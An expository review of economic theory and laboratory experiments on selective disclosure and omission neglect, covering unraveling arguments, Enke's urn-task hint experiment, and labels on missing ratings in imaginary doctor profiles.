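# Teaching people to notice and distrust missing information: prompts, feedback, training and compulsory formats

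## What silence should tell a receiver, and where the inference fails

Selective disclosure is the practice of showing people only true information, chosen because it favours whoever shows it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives two examples. A company about to sell shares presents its audited accounts and an impressive demonstration of its technology, and a furnace salesman brings a chart on which one particular model costs less over its lifetime. Everything they show may be true, but the investor and the homeowner still have to consider what was left out, and people tend to infer too little from omissions. Psychologists, economists and regulators have tried to correct this error with hints, labels, practice, training and compulsory forms. Judging these remedies requires knowing what a careful person would conclude from a missing item, which depends a good deal on who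 is silent and why.

Economists study the question as a game between a sender, who holds information and chooses what to show, and a receiver, who must judge from what the sender shows. Disclosure is verifiable, so the sender may stay silent but cannot lie. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, illustrate this with a piano. Someone who can play can prove it by playing a sonata, but someone who cannot play has no way to prove that, because a pianist could also bang on the keys. Silence is similarly inconclusive, because both good and bad senders can stay silent.

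### The unraveling argument

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) ran a laboratory game between a seller and a buyer. The seller knows a product's quality, a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can either prove it or say nothing. The buyer then guesses the number. The buyer earns more the closer the guess is to the truth, while the seller earns more the higher the guess.

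A naive receiver, who ignores the sender's reasons for staying silent, responds to silence by guessing the overall average, which is 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 do better by disclosing, so they do. The silent sellers now have a 1, a 2 or a 3, and their average is 2. Once buyers guess 2, sellers with a 3 do better by disclosing too. The average of the rest falls to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 disclose. Only the 1s are left, and disclosing makes no difference to them.

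This is the unraveling argument, which Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove it without starting from a naive buyer, by working down from the highest value. A seller with a 5 can always prove it, so that seller cannot get less than 5 in any stable outcome. Whatever that seller shows must therefore rule out every lower value, or a worse seller would copy it. A seller with a 4 then can't be mistaken for a better one, and gains by ruling out everything below 4. The same reasoning applies to each lower value in turn. In this model, a receiver correctly treats every message as coming from the worst sender who could have sent it.

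Markets plainly don't work like this. If they did, laws that compel disclosure would change little. Most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades on the door unless the law requires it, as Jin and colleagues note, and universities publicise the rankings in which they do well.

### When silence is not the worst news

The argument assumes that the sender has the information and that the receiver knows this. It also assumes that disclosure is free and that everyone agrees which values are good.

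Drop the first assumption and take 100 sellers, of whom 50 have never had their product tested and so can prove nothing. Their products average 3. The other 50 know their quality, ten at each value. If buyers start by guessing 3 after silence, the informed 4s and 5s disclose, as before. The silent group now consists of the 50 ignorant sellers and 30 informed ones, with an average of 2.63, so the informed 3s disclose too. What remains is

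(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70 = 2.57

and there the process stops, because a seller with a 2 now gains by hiding among the ignorant. The right guess after silence is 2.57. With only ten ignorant sellers in the hundred it would be 1.71, and with ninety it would be 2.94.

Dye introduced this kind of model in 1985. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the general rule that a receiver should value silence at the average for all senders who either have no evidence or have evidence worse than that same average. Exactly one number satisfies this rule. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016), in *Evidence Games*, use the example of a professor negotiating a salary with a dean. Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average, a quarter can prove that they are worth 90, and a quarter have evidence that they are worth 30. The professors with bad evidence pretend to have none, so the dean's best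 offer to a professor who shows nothing is 50. Professors who truly have no evidence therefore get less than their average worth of 60, but far more than the 30 that the unraveling argument would assign.

Hart and colleagues argue that judges and juries should be free to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence, contrary to the American reading of the Fifth Amendment. Their model supports a discount, though, not a presumption of guilt, because the silent group also includes defendants who have nothing to show. The size of the discount depends on how many of them there are. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, describe the receiver's task similarly, as weighing the chance that the sender knows nothing against the chance that they are deliberately withholding information.

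Costs also keep senders quiet, but less reliably than textbooks suggest. Suppose the sellers in the earlier example all know their quality and each must pay 0.8 to disclose. Starting from the naive guess, the 5s, 4s and 3s still find it worthwhile. A seller with a 2 would end up with 1.2 by disclosing, so prefers the 1.5 that silence brings. If the charge is 0.4, the same seller ends up with 1.6 and discloses, and the unraveling is complete. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, prove in a far more general setting that a positive cost need not prevent full disclosure. They also model the ignorant sender as one whose disclosure cost is infinite. Whether a cost prevents full disclosure depends on its size relative to the gaps between neighbouring values. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) treats a case in which the hidden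 fact is the age of a measurement. The gaps in worth between neighbouring ages shrink as measurements get older, so any positive cost rules out full disclosure.

Agreement about what is good matters because the receiver has to know what the sender wants them to believe. Hummel and colleagues compare two kinds of company manager who may or may not have news. A manager who only wants a high share price withholds extremely bad news and releases moderately bad news. A manager whose interests roughly match investors' releases extremely bad news and withholds moderately bad news. Silence should therefore worry investors much more in the first company than in the second.

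For silence to be informative, the receiver's response must also change with what the receiver believes. If an employer can only hire or not hire at a fixed wage, and would hire the average applicant anyway, a strong applicant has no reason to prove anything. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that everyone can then stay silent and still get the job, so the employer learns nothing from silence.

### Hiding an item and choosing among many

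The seller in these examples has one fact and either shows it or hides it. Most real senders have many facts but room for only a few. A newspaper, for example, can mislead readers through its choice of stories without leaving a visible gap. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of selection with plain concealment in an experiment with 414 undergraduates at Columbia and New York University.

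An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow and contained balls marked A, B, C or D. A balls made up 45% of a red urn and 10% of a yellow one, while D balls made up 10% of a red urn and 45% of a yellow one. The sender saw the urn's colour and some of its balls, and could show a limited number of those balls to the receiver, who then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more the higher this estimate was, whatever the urn's colour, and receivers earned more for accuracy. The game had six versions, in which the sender could show up to one ball or up to three, and saw either exactly that many, 10 or 50. Both players knew these numbers. Each participant kept one role for 30 rounds, changed partners at random and learned the full outcome after every round. The results below come from the last 15 rounds.

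| Balls the sender could show, and held | Share of permitted balls shown | Receivers' overshoot, in points out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 66% | 6.6 |
| 3 of 3 | 63% | 5.2 |
| 1 of 10 | 100% | 11.7 |
| 3 of 10 | 95% | 5.3 |
| 1 of 50 | 100% | 10.0 |
| 3 of 50 | 97% | 12.1 |

The overshoot is the receiver's stated probability minus the best one, given how senders in that version actually behaved.

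Senders almost never sent an empty message when they could choose which balls to show. Receivers faced an empty message in 168 of 495 cases when the sender held a single ball, but in only 2 of 540 when the sender held 50 and could show one. Concealment and selection misled receivers to a similar degree per message. Empty messages produced overshoots of 9.9 and 14.6 points in the two versions without selection, and full messages picked from a larger stock produced overshoots of 4.7 to 11.6 points. Selection misled receivers more overall because they met it in nearly every round, except in the version with three balls out of ten, where the overshoot was no larger than in the versions without selection.

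Receivers made about two thirds of the necessary correction for selection. When the sender held one ball and showed an A, the correct probability of a red urn was 45/(45 + 10), or 82%, and the average guess was also 82%. When the sender held 50 balls, even a yellow urn supplied at least one A more than 99% of the time, so an A from a sender who always shows the best ball should raise the probability of red barely above 50%. The average guess fell only to 64%. Some senders refused to show a misleading A, which puts the correct answer somewhat above 50%, but the guesses were still too high. For messages of equal quality, guesses fell by 17 points when the sender held 50 balls instead of one, and they should have fallen by 26. In the versions with three balls to show, guesses fell by 28 points and should have fallen by 43.

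It is harder to say how many people were responsible. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2024) wrote in their working paper of "some receivers" who partly neglected selection, while the final version reports the neglect as an average. An average of two thirds could mean that everybody corrects too little, or that most people correct fully and a minority takes the balls at face value. Farina and colleagues show that such a mixture would produce the pattern they found. The difference matters when designing a remedy, because a mild nudge to everyone would make the people who already correct fully too distrustful.

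### From a gap to a decision

A receiver has to notice that something is missing, see that the sender may have left it out on purpose, infer its probable value, and act on the inference. People can fail at any of these steps. Some don't notice the gap and simply average the signals they see, a habit that *What You See Is All There Is* examines. Others notice it but still guess too high, as the buyers of Jin and colleagues did. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, an experiment on products with two attributes, showing only one attribute did not make receivers more suspicious of the other, although senders expected it to. Hagenbach and Saucet (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, found that people read messages less skeptically when the skeptical reading threatened their self-image. A receiver who infers correctly may still do nothing about it, for instance because the suspicion is too weak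 to change a yes-or-no decision.

Each remedy works on one or more of these steps. A hint, or a label on a blank, helps people notice that information is missing. Taking a turn as the sender should make the motive for silence easier to see, as should a professional duty to question what a client presents. Feedback about hidden values gives receivers the number they would otherwise have to infer, and training in case-by-case reasoning is meant to improve the inference.

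A compulsory format removes the need for the inference. If every seller must print the quality on the box, the buyer reads a 2 and has nothing to deduce. But the gain can be small. Farina and colleagues simulated a rule that forced every sender with one ball to show it. The correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess stayed at 0.32, and rose to 0.34 only on the assumption that receivers would also read the compulsory evidence correctly on average. This was partly because some senders had been using silence honestly, by holding back a good ball when the urn was yellow, which the rule prevented. Where senders pick three balls out of 50, requiring them to show three changes almost nothing, because they already do. The rule would have to specify which items to show, or require more of them. In theory, a larger number always helps the receiver. In the laboratory, going from one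 ball to three raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62 when senders held ten balls, but with 50 balls it went from 0.23 to 0.15, a difference that was not statistically significant.

All these remedies should aim for calibrated skepticism, which means lowering an estimate by exactly as much as the silence warrants. In the market where half the sellers are ignorant, a naive buyer who guesses 3 after silence is off by 0.43. A buyer who has learned to assume the worst guesses 1 and is off by 1.57, which is worse than the naive buyer. The right reduction depends on what information the sender probably has. In an example from Rappoport (2025), a prosecutor picks jurors partly for their beliefs about what evidence is available, and wants the least skeptical ones. A juror who thinks there was a camera on the corner will be more suspicious of missing footage than one who doesn't.

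Lower guesses after silence are therefore weak evidence that a remedy works. If every silent sender in an experiment is hiding a 1, a calibrated receiver and a cynic will both guess 1. Their guesses differ only when some information is missing for innocent reasons, or when the sender has shown everything and a skeptical receiver has no reason to lower the estimate. An intervention that lowers people's estimates in those cases too has failed by this standard, because it has only taught them to distrust everything.

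## A one-line hint about the signals a person does not see

The simplest remedy is a sentence reminding people that something is missing. It can help only if they would otherwise not think of the missing items and can work out the rest once reminded. Benjamin Enke, an economist at Harvard, tested both conditions experimentally in *What You See Is All There Is* (2020). A computer following a known rule replaced the human sender, so participants did not have to guess at anyone's motives.

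### The task

Participants at a laboratory in Bonn had to estimate the average of six numbers. The computer drew the numbers from an urn of balls marked 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, replacing each ball after the draw.

Each participant first saw one of the six balls, picked at random, and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The instructions explained that it was in participants' interest to guess the same side of 100 as the first ball, and 93% of first guesses did. The computer then showed every remaining ball on the same side as the guess. If there were fewer than three, it added random balls from the other side to make three. The participant then gave a final estimate. Enke meant the rule to resemble a social network that filters out stories its users would disagree with.

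Suppose the first ball is a 130, the participant guesses high, and the computer then shows 110, 130 and 150. Two balls stay hidden. Both must be below 100, because the computer would otherwise have shown them, so each is a 50, a 70 or a 90 and is worth 70 on average. The best estimate is

(130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

whereas the four visible balls average 130.

This was the Selected treatment, with 74 participants. Another 38, in the Control treatment, saw the same balls plus a 70 for every hidden ball below 100 and a 130 for every hidden ball above 100. In the example, their screens would have shown two extra 70s. The two groups had the same information, but the Selected group had to work out the 70s themselves. Before starting, everyone had to correctly answer questions about the rule, such as which balls the computer would always show after a high guess.

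Each person did eight tasks, two to a screen, and one randomly chosen decision determined their pay. A perfect estimate earned €18, and pay fell with the square of the error, reaching zero at an error of about 9.5. Answering 130 in the example would earn nothing even in the best case, where both hidden balls are 90s and the true average is 116.7.

### The neglect score

To compare answers across tasks, Enke placed each one on a scale:

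neglect score = (answer − correct answer) / (average of visible balls − correct answer)

A correct answer scores 0, and the average of the visible balls scores 1. In the example these two answers are 20 points apart, so an answer of 120 scores 0.5. An answer of 106 scores −0.2, a sign of overcorrection.

Control participants did well, and 80% of them had a most typical score of exactly 0. The mean score in Selected was 0.49. One of the eight tasks had the same two benchmarks as the example and showed participants 150, 110, 150 and 110. The average answer in that task was 109.8 in Control and 119.4 in Selected.

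Although the mean was near one half, most participants usually made either the full correction or none. Enke pooled Selected with two similar treatments and found the score that recurred most often in each person's answers. For 60% of participants, it was 0 or 1. Farina and colleagues could not tell from their averages whether everybody corrected too little or a minority did not correct at all. Enke's results favour the second possibility.

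The split is less clear than it seems, though. Only 53% of participants gave at least three answers out of eight that matched their own type. Of these, 87% were exact reasoners or full neglecters, or a little under half of all participants. The less consistent participants' answers varied from task to task, with an average score of 0.35. Rounding may also have produced some exact matches by accident, since 84% of answers were multiples of 5, as the two benchmarks usually were.

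### What the hint changed

In the Nudge treatment, 72 people did the same tasks with one added line, a hint to "pay attention to those randomly drawn balls that are not shown to you". The line appeared at the end of the instructions and on every decision screen. It gave neither the balls' values nor a method for including them. For comparison, Enke repeated the Selected treatment with 75 new people in the same sessions, randomly assigning participants to the two treatments.

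Without the hint, the median and mean neglect scores were both 0.50. With it, the median was 0.10 and the mean was 0.30. In the example, where the correct answer is 110, the median answer would move from 120 to 112 and the mean answer from 120 to 116. The typical answer was then nearly right, but a sizeable minority were still far off. If every answer had been either exactly right or a plain average of the visible balls, the share of plain averages would have fallen from about 50% to about 30%.

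These figures come from fewer than 150 people, and the size of the effect is uncertain. The main estimate for the mean is a drop of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.09, so the true effect in the example could plausibly be anything from half a point to seven and a half points. When Enke kept all the extreme answers, the estimate was 0.18 or 0.19, at the edge of statistical significance. People who saw the hint didn't earn more on average (€12.18, against €12.48), but only one decision per person counted for pay, so that comparison is very noisy.

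There is little sign that the hint made people too suspicious, since a median of 0.10 is still slightly on the trusting side. But the test was lenient, because the hint was never wrong. For anyone who followed the first ball, every task had one or two missing balls, and they always lay on the opposite side of 100 from the guess. Enke's participants never judged a complete set of balls with the hint on the screen, so the experiment can't show whether they would have discounted that too.

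### Not thought of, or too hard?

People might average the visible balls because the hidden ones never come to mind, or because they think of the hidden balls but fail to work out what they are worth. A reminder should help much more in the first case, so the hint's success is evidence that the hidden balls don't come to mind. Enke looked for further evidence in four more treatments, each with 75 participants.

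The Random treatment removed the biased selection. The truth was now the average of eight balls, and the participant saw four of them, chosen at random. A hidden ball was therefore worth 100, the average of the whole urn. If the four visible balls averaged 130, the correct answer was

(4 × 130 + 4 × 100) / 8 = 115

Someone who struggled only with the selection rule should have got this right. Yet neglect scores were statistically indistinguishable from those in Selected, and Enke reports in an appendix that the average answer was 120.4 in a task with exactly these numbers. This looks more like omission neglect, a failure to notice that relevant information is missing, than like excessive trust in a biased source.

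However, an answer equal to the average of the visible balls does not show whether a person forgot the hidden ones or remembered them and assumed that they had the same average.

The other three treatments varied the arithmetic but kept the inference the same. In Simple, half the balls in the urn were 70s and half were 130s. In Complex, half were 70s and the rest were 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150. In both treatments, every ball hidden after a high first guess was a 70, so participants didn't have to calculate its value. But in one task, the screen showed four 130s in Simple, and 150, 104, 148 and 114 in Complex. The Few treatment used the Complex urn with only two draws, so in that task the participant saw one 150 and had to remember one hidden 70.

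If people had mainly struggled to value the hidden balls, neglect should have been equal in the Simple, Few and Complex conditions. The median neglect score was 0 in both Simple and Few, and the means were 0.13 and 0.22. Scores in Complex were roughly 0.2 to 0.3 higher, even though people spent about 23 seconds longer on the tasks than in Simple and half a minute longer than in Few. Enke concludes that working with awkward numbers used up attention that people might otherwise have given to what was missing.

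That is plausible, but the easier treatments may also have made the gap easier to notice. Four identical 130s look odd to anyone who knows that half the balls in the urn are 70s, and one missing ball out of two is harder to overlook than two out of six. Either way, people's errors depended on whether they noticed the gap.

Most participants could do the necessary sum. When Enke asked them to estimate the average of ten balls that they knew were all above 100, and then of ten balls below 100, almost 80% gave the right answers. The remaining fifth may partly explain why neglect survived the hint, and Enke suggests that some people also struggled with the logic of selection. Someone could also take the hint seriously but value each hidden ball at 100, the average of the urn. In the example, that person would answer (520 + 200) / 6 = 120, which still scores 0.5. Nothing in the hint indicated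 that the hidden balls were low, and a person who had forgotten the computer's rule would have had no reason to think so.

### Feedback, effort and other people's answers

Enke also tried feedback with another 75 people, who did six extra tasks before the usual eight. After every screen they saw their own estimate, the true value and what the estimate would have earned. Their scores on the usual eight tasks were almost the same as in Selected and did not improve from round to round.

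The design may partly explain this. Participants learned the true average but never saw the hidden balls, so someone who had answered 130 and then learned that the truth was 106.7 could have blamed bad luck. Neglect makes estimates too high after a high first guess and too low after a low one, so a person who checked only whether they usually guessed too high would have missed part of the pattern. There were also only fourteen tasks, and disclosure games with dozens of rounds are a fairer test of feedback.

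Feedback can even entrench the error when people's own judgments determine what they see next. González, De Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions*, describe how this could happen in police work. If officers ignore how their predictions influence which data they collect, they draw the wrong conclusions from the results and keep their distorted beliefs.

Telling people to take more time seems unlikely to help much. Slower participants neglected the signals they did not see less, but the relationship was weak. Taken at face value, it implies that someone who neglected those signals completely would need about four more minutes per task to reach the correct answer, when the average time was 48 seconds. Showing one task per screen instead of two also made little difference, with a mean score of 0.42 compared with 0.49 in Enke's main treatment.

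An alternative to a hint is to show people that others reached a different answer. In earlier experiments, Enke had participants estimate a value, showed them the estimates of two others from the same session, and let them revise their own. The written instructions stressed that all of them had identical information, and the experimenters read a summary aloud so that everybody knew this. Most people repeated their first answer exactly, both among those who had accounted for selection in previous tasks and, by a slightly smaller majority, among those who hadn't.

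Enke's 2017 working paper suggests that the neglecters were fairly confident in their own approach, and they had no particular reason to change it. Another person's estimate of 110 showed disagreement, but not that this person had counted two balls that weren't on the screen. With so many neglecters in the room, both of the others could easily have made the same mistake. A short explanation with each estimate might have worked better, but the experiment didn't include one.

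### An earlier version of the experiment

The disagreement treatment belonged to a set of experiments from 2015 and 2016, which also serve as a replication. The truth in these experiments was the average of 15 draws. The participant and five computer players each received one signal and joined a red or a blue group depending on whether their signal was above or below 100. Participants then saw mainly the signals of their own group. The Selected treatment had 48 people and Control had 30. Enke again found neglect on average, clusters of answers at 0 and 1, less neglect with simpler numbers, and a significant effect of a hint.

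Enke's 2017 working paper drew a bolder conclusion, that "most people can be debiased through a simple attentional nudge". The 2020 article reports a reduction of about half, which is the safer figure because the later task was cleaner. In the earlier task, with 15 draws, participants also had to allow for nine balls about which nobody had received a signal, and most ignored those even in the Control group. The two series show that the hint works in both tasks, but the same author ran both in the same laboratory, so they don't show whether it would work in a different population.

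### Advertisements for mutual funds

A similar cue had already worked on investors. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, began with archival data on the funds that companies choose to advertise. The median performance rank of these funds was between the 79th and 100th percentiles, so an investor who takes them as typical of the company will overrate it.

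In the first of two experiments, both novice investors and financial professionals made this mistake, except when the advertisement made the selection transparent. The second experiment tested what Koehler and Mercer call a sample space cue, which points to the whole set the advertised items came from. The cue corrected the mistake for a large, well-known company, although individual differences in statistical reasoning also mattered. Koehler and Mercer concluded that people generally understand selection but tend to ignore the set the sample came from. Enke's treatments later supported much the same conclusion with a more exact measure.

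Enke's participants knew the selection rule, were paid for accuracy and estimated a number with a known correct value, but the urn task did not resemble a real purchase. Koehler and Mercer used a realistic message and included professionals. According to Enke's 2017 working paper, however, they did not pay participants for accuracy, and the participants did not know the process behind the data. Their results are good evidence that a cue makes people discount an advertised record, but weaker evidence that people discount it by the right amount.

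Newer trials have moved closer to practical use. In one experiment in the AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists register trials in advance, participants estimate the average number of crimes in a city from one neighbourhood at a time. Neighbourhoods differ in how often residents report crimes, and the researchers planned to test low-cost interventions that might lead people to allow for this. *Selective Information Processing* (Capillera, 2025) is a registered field experiment with the Bavarian interior ministry that uses interactive online lessons, including one built around a simulated social media feed. Because these lessons involve much more than a one-line hint, a positive result would not show that one line is enough.

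### Permanent hints and unknown gaps

Enke's hint was on every decision screen, but participants saw only four of those screens in a session of about 50 minutes. No treatment removed the hint halfway through, so it is unclear whether participants had learned a habit or were responding to the reminder each time. It is also unclear whether they would still read the hint after hundreds of screens.

Fund advertisements offer a rough comparison. The US securities regulator requires them to warn that past returns do not guarantee future returns (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010, *Worthless Warnings?*). Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton tested a standard disclaimer of this sort in two experiments where the sensible choice was the fund with the lower fee. Among 400 experienced investors, the disclaimer did not make that choice more common. It did not help 596 people without investment experience either,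 and it pushed people with low financial literacy towards the expensive fund. A message about the benefits of low fees did influence the inexperienced group.

Familiarity may be one reason the standard warning failed. Another is its wording, which concerns the future of the fund on display and doesn't mention the funds the company left out. The more successful message dealt directly with the choice people had to make. Enke's hint was similarly specific, and a vaguer line such as "this information may be incomplete" might be much less effective.

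A permanent hint also appears when nothing is missing. In Enke's tasks something was always missing, so participants had no reason to start ignoring the hint. Where most messages are complete, readers could reasonably learn to ignore it, or they could keep discounting complete messages. A hint that appears only when something is missing would avoid both problems, but someone would have to know that something is missing.

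Not knowing the number of missing items is a harder problem. Enke's participants knew that there were six balls, so they could count the gaps. Suppose instead that someone sees the same four balls, with an average of 130, and knows that any hidden ball is worth 70 but not how many there are. The correct answer depends heavily on the number:

| Hidden balls | Correct answer |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 130 |
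| 1 | 118 |
| 2 | 110 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 6 | 94 |

With a reminder to consider the hidden balls, this person knows to go below 130, but not how far. An answer of 94 is excellent if six balls are hidden, but badly wrong if none are. Newspaper readers and investors are usually in this position, because they rarely know how many stories an editor turned down or how many funds a company runs. They would need an estimate of the total as well as the hint. Labelling each gap, as researchers have tried with missing product facts, at least lets people count what is missing.

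## Labelling the gap in a doctor's profile

Unlike a hint, which reminds people that something is missing, a label can show them where, and sometimes why. Sah and Read compared several labels in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, using experiments with imaginary doctors. Participants played patients searching for a doctor online who found a profile with one of the doctor's patient ratings missing.

### Missing by chance or by choice

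The first experiment had 493 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They read that researchers had asked many doctors in an American city for their average ratings, from 0 to 100, on quality of care, trustworthiness, availability, bedside manner and value for money. The city's averages were between 78 and 85. Participants then saw four of the five ratings for one doctor, Dr Y, and guessed the fifth.

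The average guess was 77.0 among people who read that the researchers had removed the rating at random, 75.9 among those who read that Dr Y "did not provide" it, and 70.4 among those who read that Dr Y "refused to provide" it.

A rating that a doctor withheld is probably bad, while one removed at random reveals nothing about the doctor. Yet participants treated "did not provide" almost like random removal. Their guesses were 1.1 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 2.7 points. Guesses fell a further 5.6 points when the doctor "refused", about twice that upper limit.

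Sah and Read call this strategic naivety and describe the two labels as theoretically equivalent, but their meanings differ slightly in ordinary English. A doctor who did not provide a rating may have overlooked the request, so it was reasonable to be somewhat less suspicious of that doctor than of one who refused.

Guesses about the refusing doctor also varied more, with a standard deviation of 10.0 points compared with 6.1. Sah and Read suggest that some people ignored the refusal while others reacted to it, which would resemble the split Enke found in the urn task.

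### The rating at which silence stops paying

Participants in the first experiment knew the city's averages but not the lowest rating any doctor had received, so it is hard to say what rating assuming the worst would have implied. In the second experiment, Sah and Read told 1,104 participants that trustworthiness ratings in the region ran from 51 to 99. Participants then rated how likely they were to choose a Dr Green on a scale from 0 to 100.

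Some participants saw a complete profile with a trustworthiness rating of 52, 75 or 99. For the others, Sah and Read removed the trustworthiness row, left the field blank, or filled it with "Doctor did not provide" or "Doctor refused to provide". Participants who saw no row could notice the gap only by remembering that doctors received five ratings and counting four in the profile.

The complete profiles show how much a disclosed rating was worth to the doctor. Sah and Read fitted a straight line to them:

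choice likelihood = −4.55 + 0.84 × rating

When Dr Green refused, the average likelihood was 49.42. The disclosed rating that would have produced the same likelihood is

(49.42 + 4.55) / 0.84 = 64.25

This is the breakeven rating. Only doctors rated above it do better by disclosing their rating than by refusing. In the table, the likelihoods for the other three profiles come from putting their published breakeven ratings back into the equation.

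| What the profile showed | Likelihood of choosing Dr Green | Breakeven rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No row | 68.2 | 86.6 |
| Blank field | 65.5 | 83.4 |
| "Doctor did not provide" | 60.1 | 77.0 |
| "Doctor refused to provide" | 49.4 | 64.3 |

If doctors' ratings were spread evenly between 51 and 99, about 74% of doctors would gain by leaving the rating row off their profiles without notice, but only about 28% would gain if a label showed that they had refused to disclose the rating.

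Even so, a very poor doctor gains by refusing. Dr Green's average likelihood was 34.6 with a disclosed rating of 52, about 15 points lower than with a refusal. Patients who saw the refusal couldn't tell whether the doctor's rating was 52 or 64, and they guessed 67.3 on average. The worst doctors benefited because this guess was far too high for them. It was also too high for the whole group of doctors who gain by refusing, who would average about 58 if ratings were evenly spread. If patients learned this and lowered their guess, the better doctors in the group would start to disclose, and unraveling would begin.

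The straight line probably overstates the breakeven ratings for the unlabelled gaps. It gives a doctor with a disclosed rating of 75 a likelihood of 58.5, but Sah and Read report that profiles with no row or a blank field did about as well as the profile with a disclosed 75, which suggests that the true likelihood was in the high sixties. The breakeven rating for an unlabelled gap would then be closer to 75 than to 85. If the line instead runs from the measured likelihood at a rating of 52 to a likelihood of 67 at a rating of 75, the breakeven for "refused" drops only slightly, to between 62 and 63. The strong label still helps the patient most, but its advantage over no label shrinks from about 22 points to about 13.

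### Why an absent row goes unnoticed

Consumer psychologists had studied omission neglect for years before Sah and Read, mostly with products whose descriptions were simply short. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) describes a 1992 experiment in which people judged a camera from either a few good features or many. Those who didn't know a lot about cameras liked it equally well and were equally confident in both cases.

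Their explanation is that people judge what matters by what the description mentions. In one experiment, 171 students read four comments about a bicycle and then listed the features they considered most important in any bicycle. On average they named 2.25 of the four features they had just read about, and 1.23 of four others that a different group had read about. Students who knew a lot about bicycles showed no significant difference, but there were only 18 of them.

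If the description sets the criteria, reminding people of the full set should help. Another 98 students read about three strengths of a car and then divided 100 points of importance among its features. Some received a list of nine features and others a list of only the three they had read about, and both lists ended with a line for "all other attributes". The three features should have received the same share on either list, but they got 35% on the long list and 81% on the short one. The long list also lowered the car's average rating from 1.65 to 0.31 on a scale from −4 to 4.

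Describing a second car had a similar but smaller effect. A car with three known strengths scored 1.29 when students saw it alone, and 0.66 when they also read about a car with six other strengths. The second description may have reminded them of what the first one lacked. But as Sanbonmatsu and colleagues acknowledge, it may just have made the first car look worse by comparison.

Nobody knew how good the car really was, so the more moderate scores weren't necessarily more accurate. But the experiments help explain the results for Dr Green. A patient who sees four ratings and no fifth row may conclude that four ratings are enough to judge a doctor.

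People's state of mind also affects what they notice. *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* (Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues, 2014) found that people detect omissions more readily when they think in concrete terms or about the near future. Good moods may help too. In the first experiment of *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022), 39 students did a word-association task with either cheerful or neutral words and then read a short advertisement for a pen. The cheerful group's interest in buying it was 1.2 points lower on a seven-point scale. Such effects are hard to use in practice because a website's designers have much less control over visitors' moods than over the site's labels.

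### Guessing the value and asking for the reason

A website could also ask people to think about the gap before they judge. In *Debiasing omission neglect*, Kardes, Posavac and colleagues (2006) found that people who first estimated the missing information gave more moderate evaluations. Sah and Read tried the same in their second experiment. Half the participants who saw an incomplete profile estimated Dr Green's trustworthiness before stating how likely they were to choose the doctor. Sah and Read expected this to lower the likelihood, but it made no significant difference.

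This may be because people who estimated first gave Dr Green 74.8 on average, almost exactly the middle of the range from 51 to 99, and a middling estimate gives little reason to avoid a doctor. Estimating made them consider the missing value, but it didn't require them to ask why the doctor had withheld it. Most of them had also already seen a blank field or a label, so only those who had seen no row at all learned of the gap from the question.

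In their third experiment, Sah and Read therefore looked at the reason for the gap. The 709 participants saw a doctor's profile without the patient satisfaction rating, which ran from one to five stars. Some read that the doctor "did not provide" the rating, and others that the doctor "declined to provide" it. Half the participants judged the doctor straight away. The others first wrote down why they thought the rating was missing and considered the lowest rating this doctor would have published. The table shows the average likelihood of choosing the doctor, with the guessed rating in brackets.

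| Label | Judged straight away | Judged after the questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Did not provide" | 41.7 (2.73 stars) | 35.7 (2.57 stars) |
| "Declined to provide" | 34.3 (2.42 stars) | 39.0 (2.58 stars) |

The questions made people more wary under the mild label but not under the strong one, where the likelihood of choosing the doctor rose by 4.7 points, just short of statistical significance. After answering, both groups guessed almost the same rating. Perhaps people relied on their own explanations once they had written them down, and paid less attention to the label's wording.

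Three quarters of all participants suspected that the rating was bad in some way, but only one wrote that the doctor probably had a single star. Another 15% suggested that the doctor considered such ratings irrelevant or unreliable, and 13% thought of an innocent cause such as forgetfulness or a technical problem.

On average, participants thought the lowest rating the doctor would publish was 3.24 stars. If a doctor would publish a 4 but not a 3, a missing rating must be a 1, a 2 or a 3, and 2.6 is a sensible guess if most of the doctors who stay silent have a 3. These participants took the first step of the unraveling argument but didn't go on to ask why a doctor with a 3 would stay silent once patients had begun to suspect a 2.

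### Comparing four doctors

A missing rating should be easier to notice when other doctors have published theirs. In the fourth experiment, 117 students judged four doctors and could move freely between the profiles. The experiment focused on Doctor X, who had a trustworthiness rating of 50 on a scale from 30 to 90 and a strong financial conflict of interest. One group of students saw both facts. For the other groups, Sah and Read removed the rows, left the fields blank, or wrote "declined to disclose" in them. They also hid one item for each of two other doctors.

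The average likelihood of choosing Doctor X was 44.8 with full disclosure, 69.5 with the rows removed, 67.1 with blank fields and 48.0 with the label. Students who saw blank fields could check that other doctors had filled them in, but this comparison alone didn't make them very suspicious, as their average was still more than 20 points higher than that of students given full disclosure.

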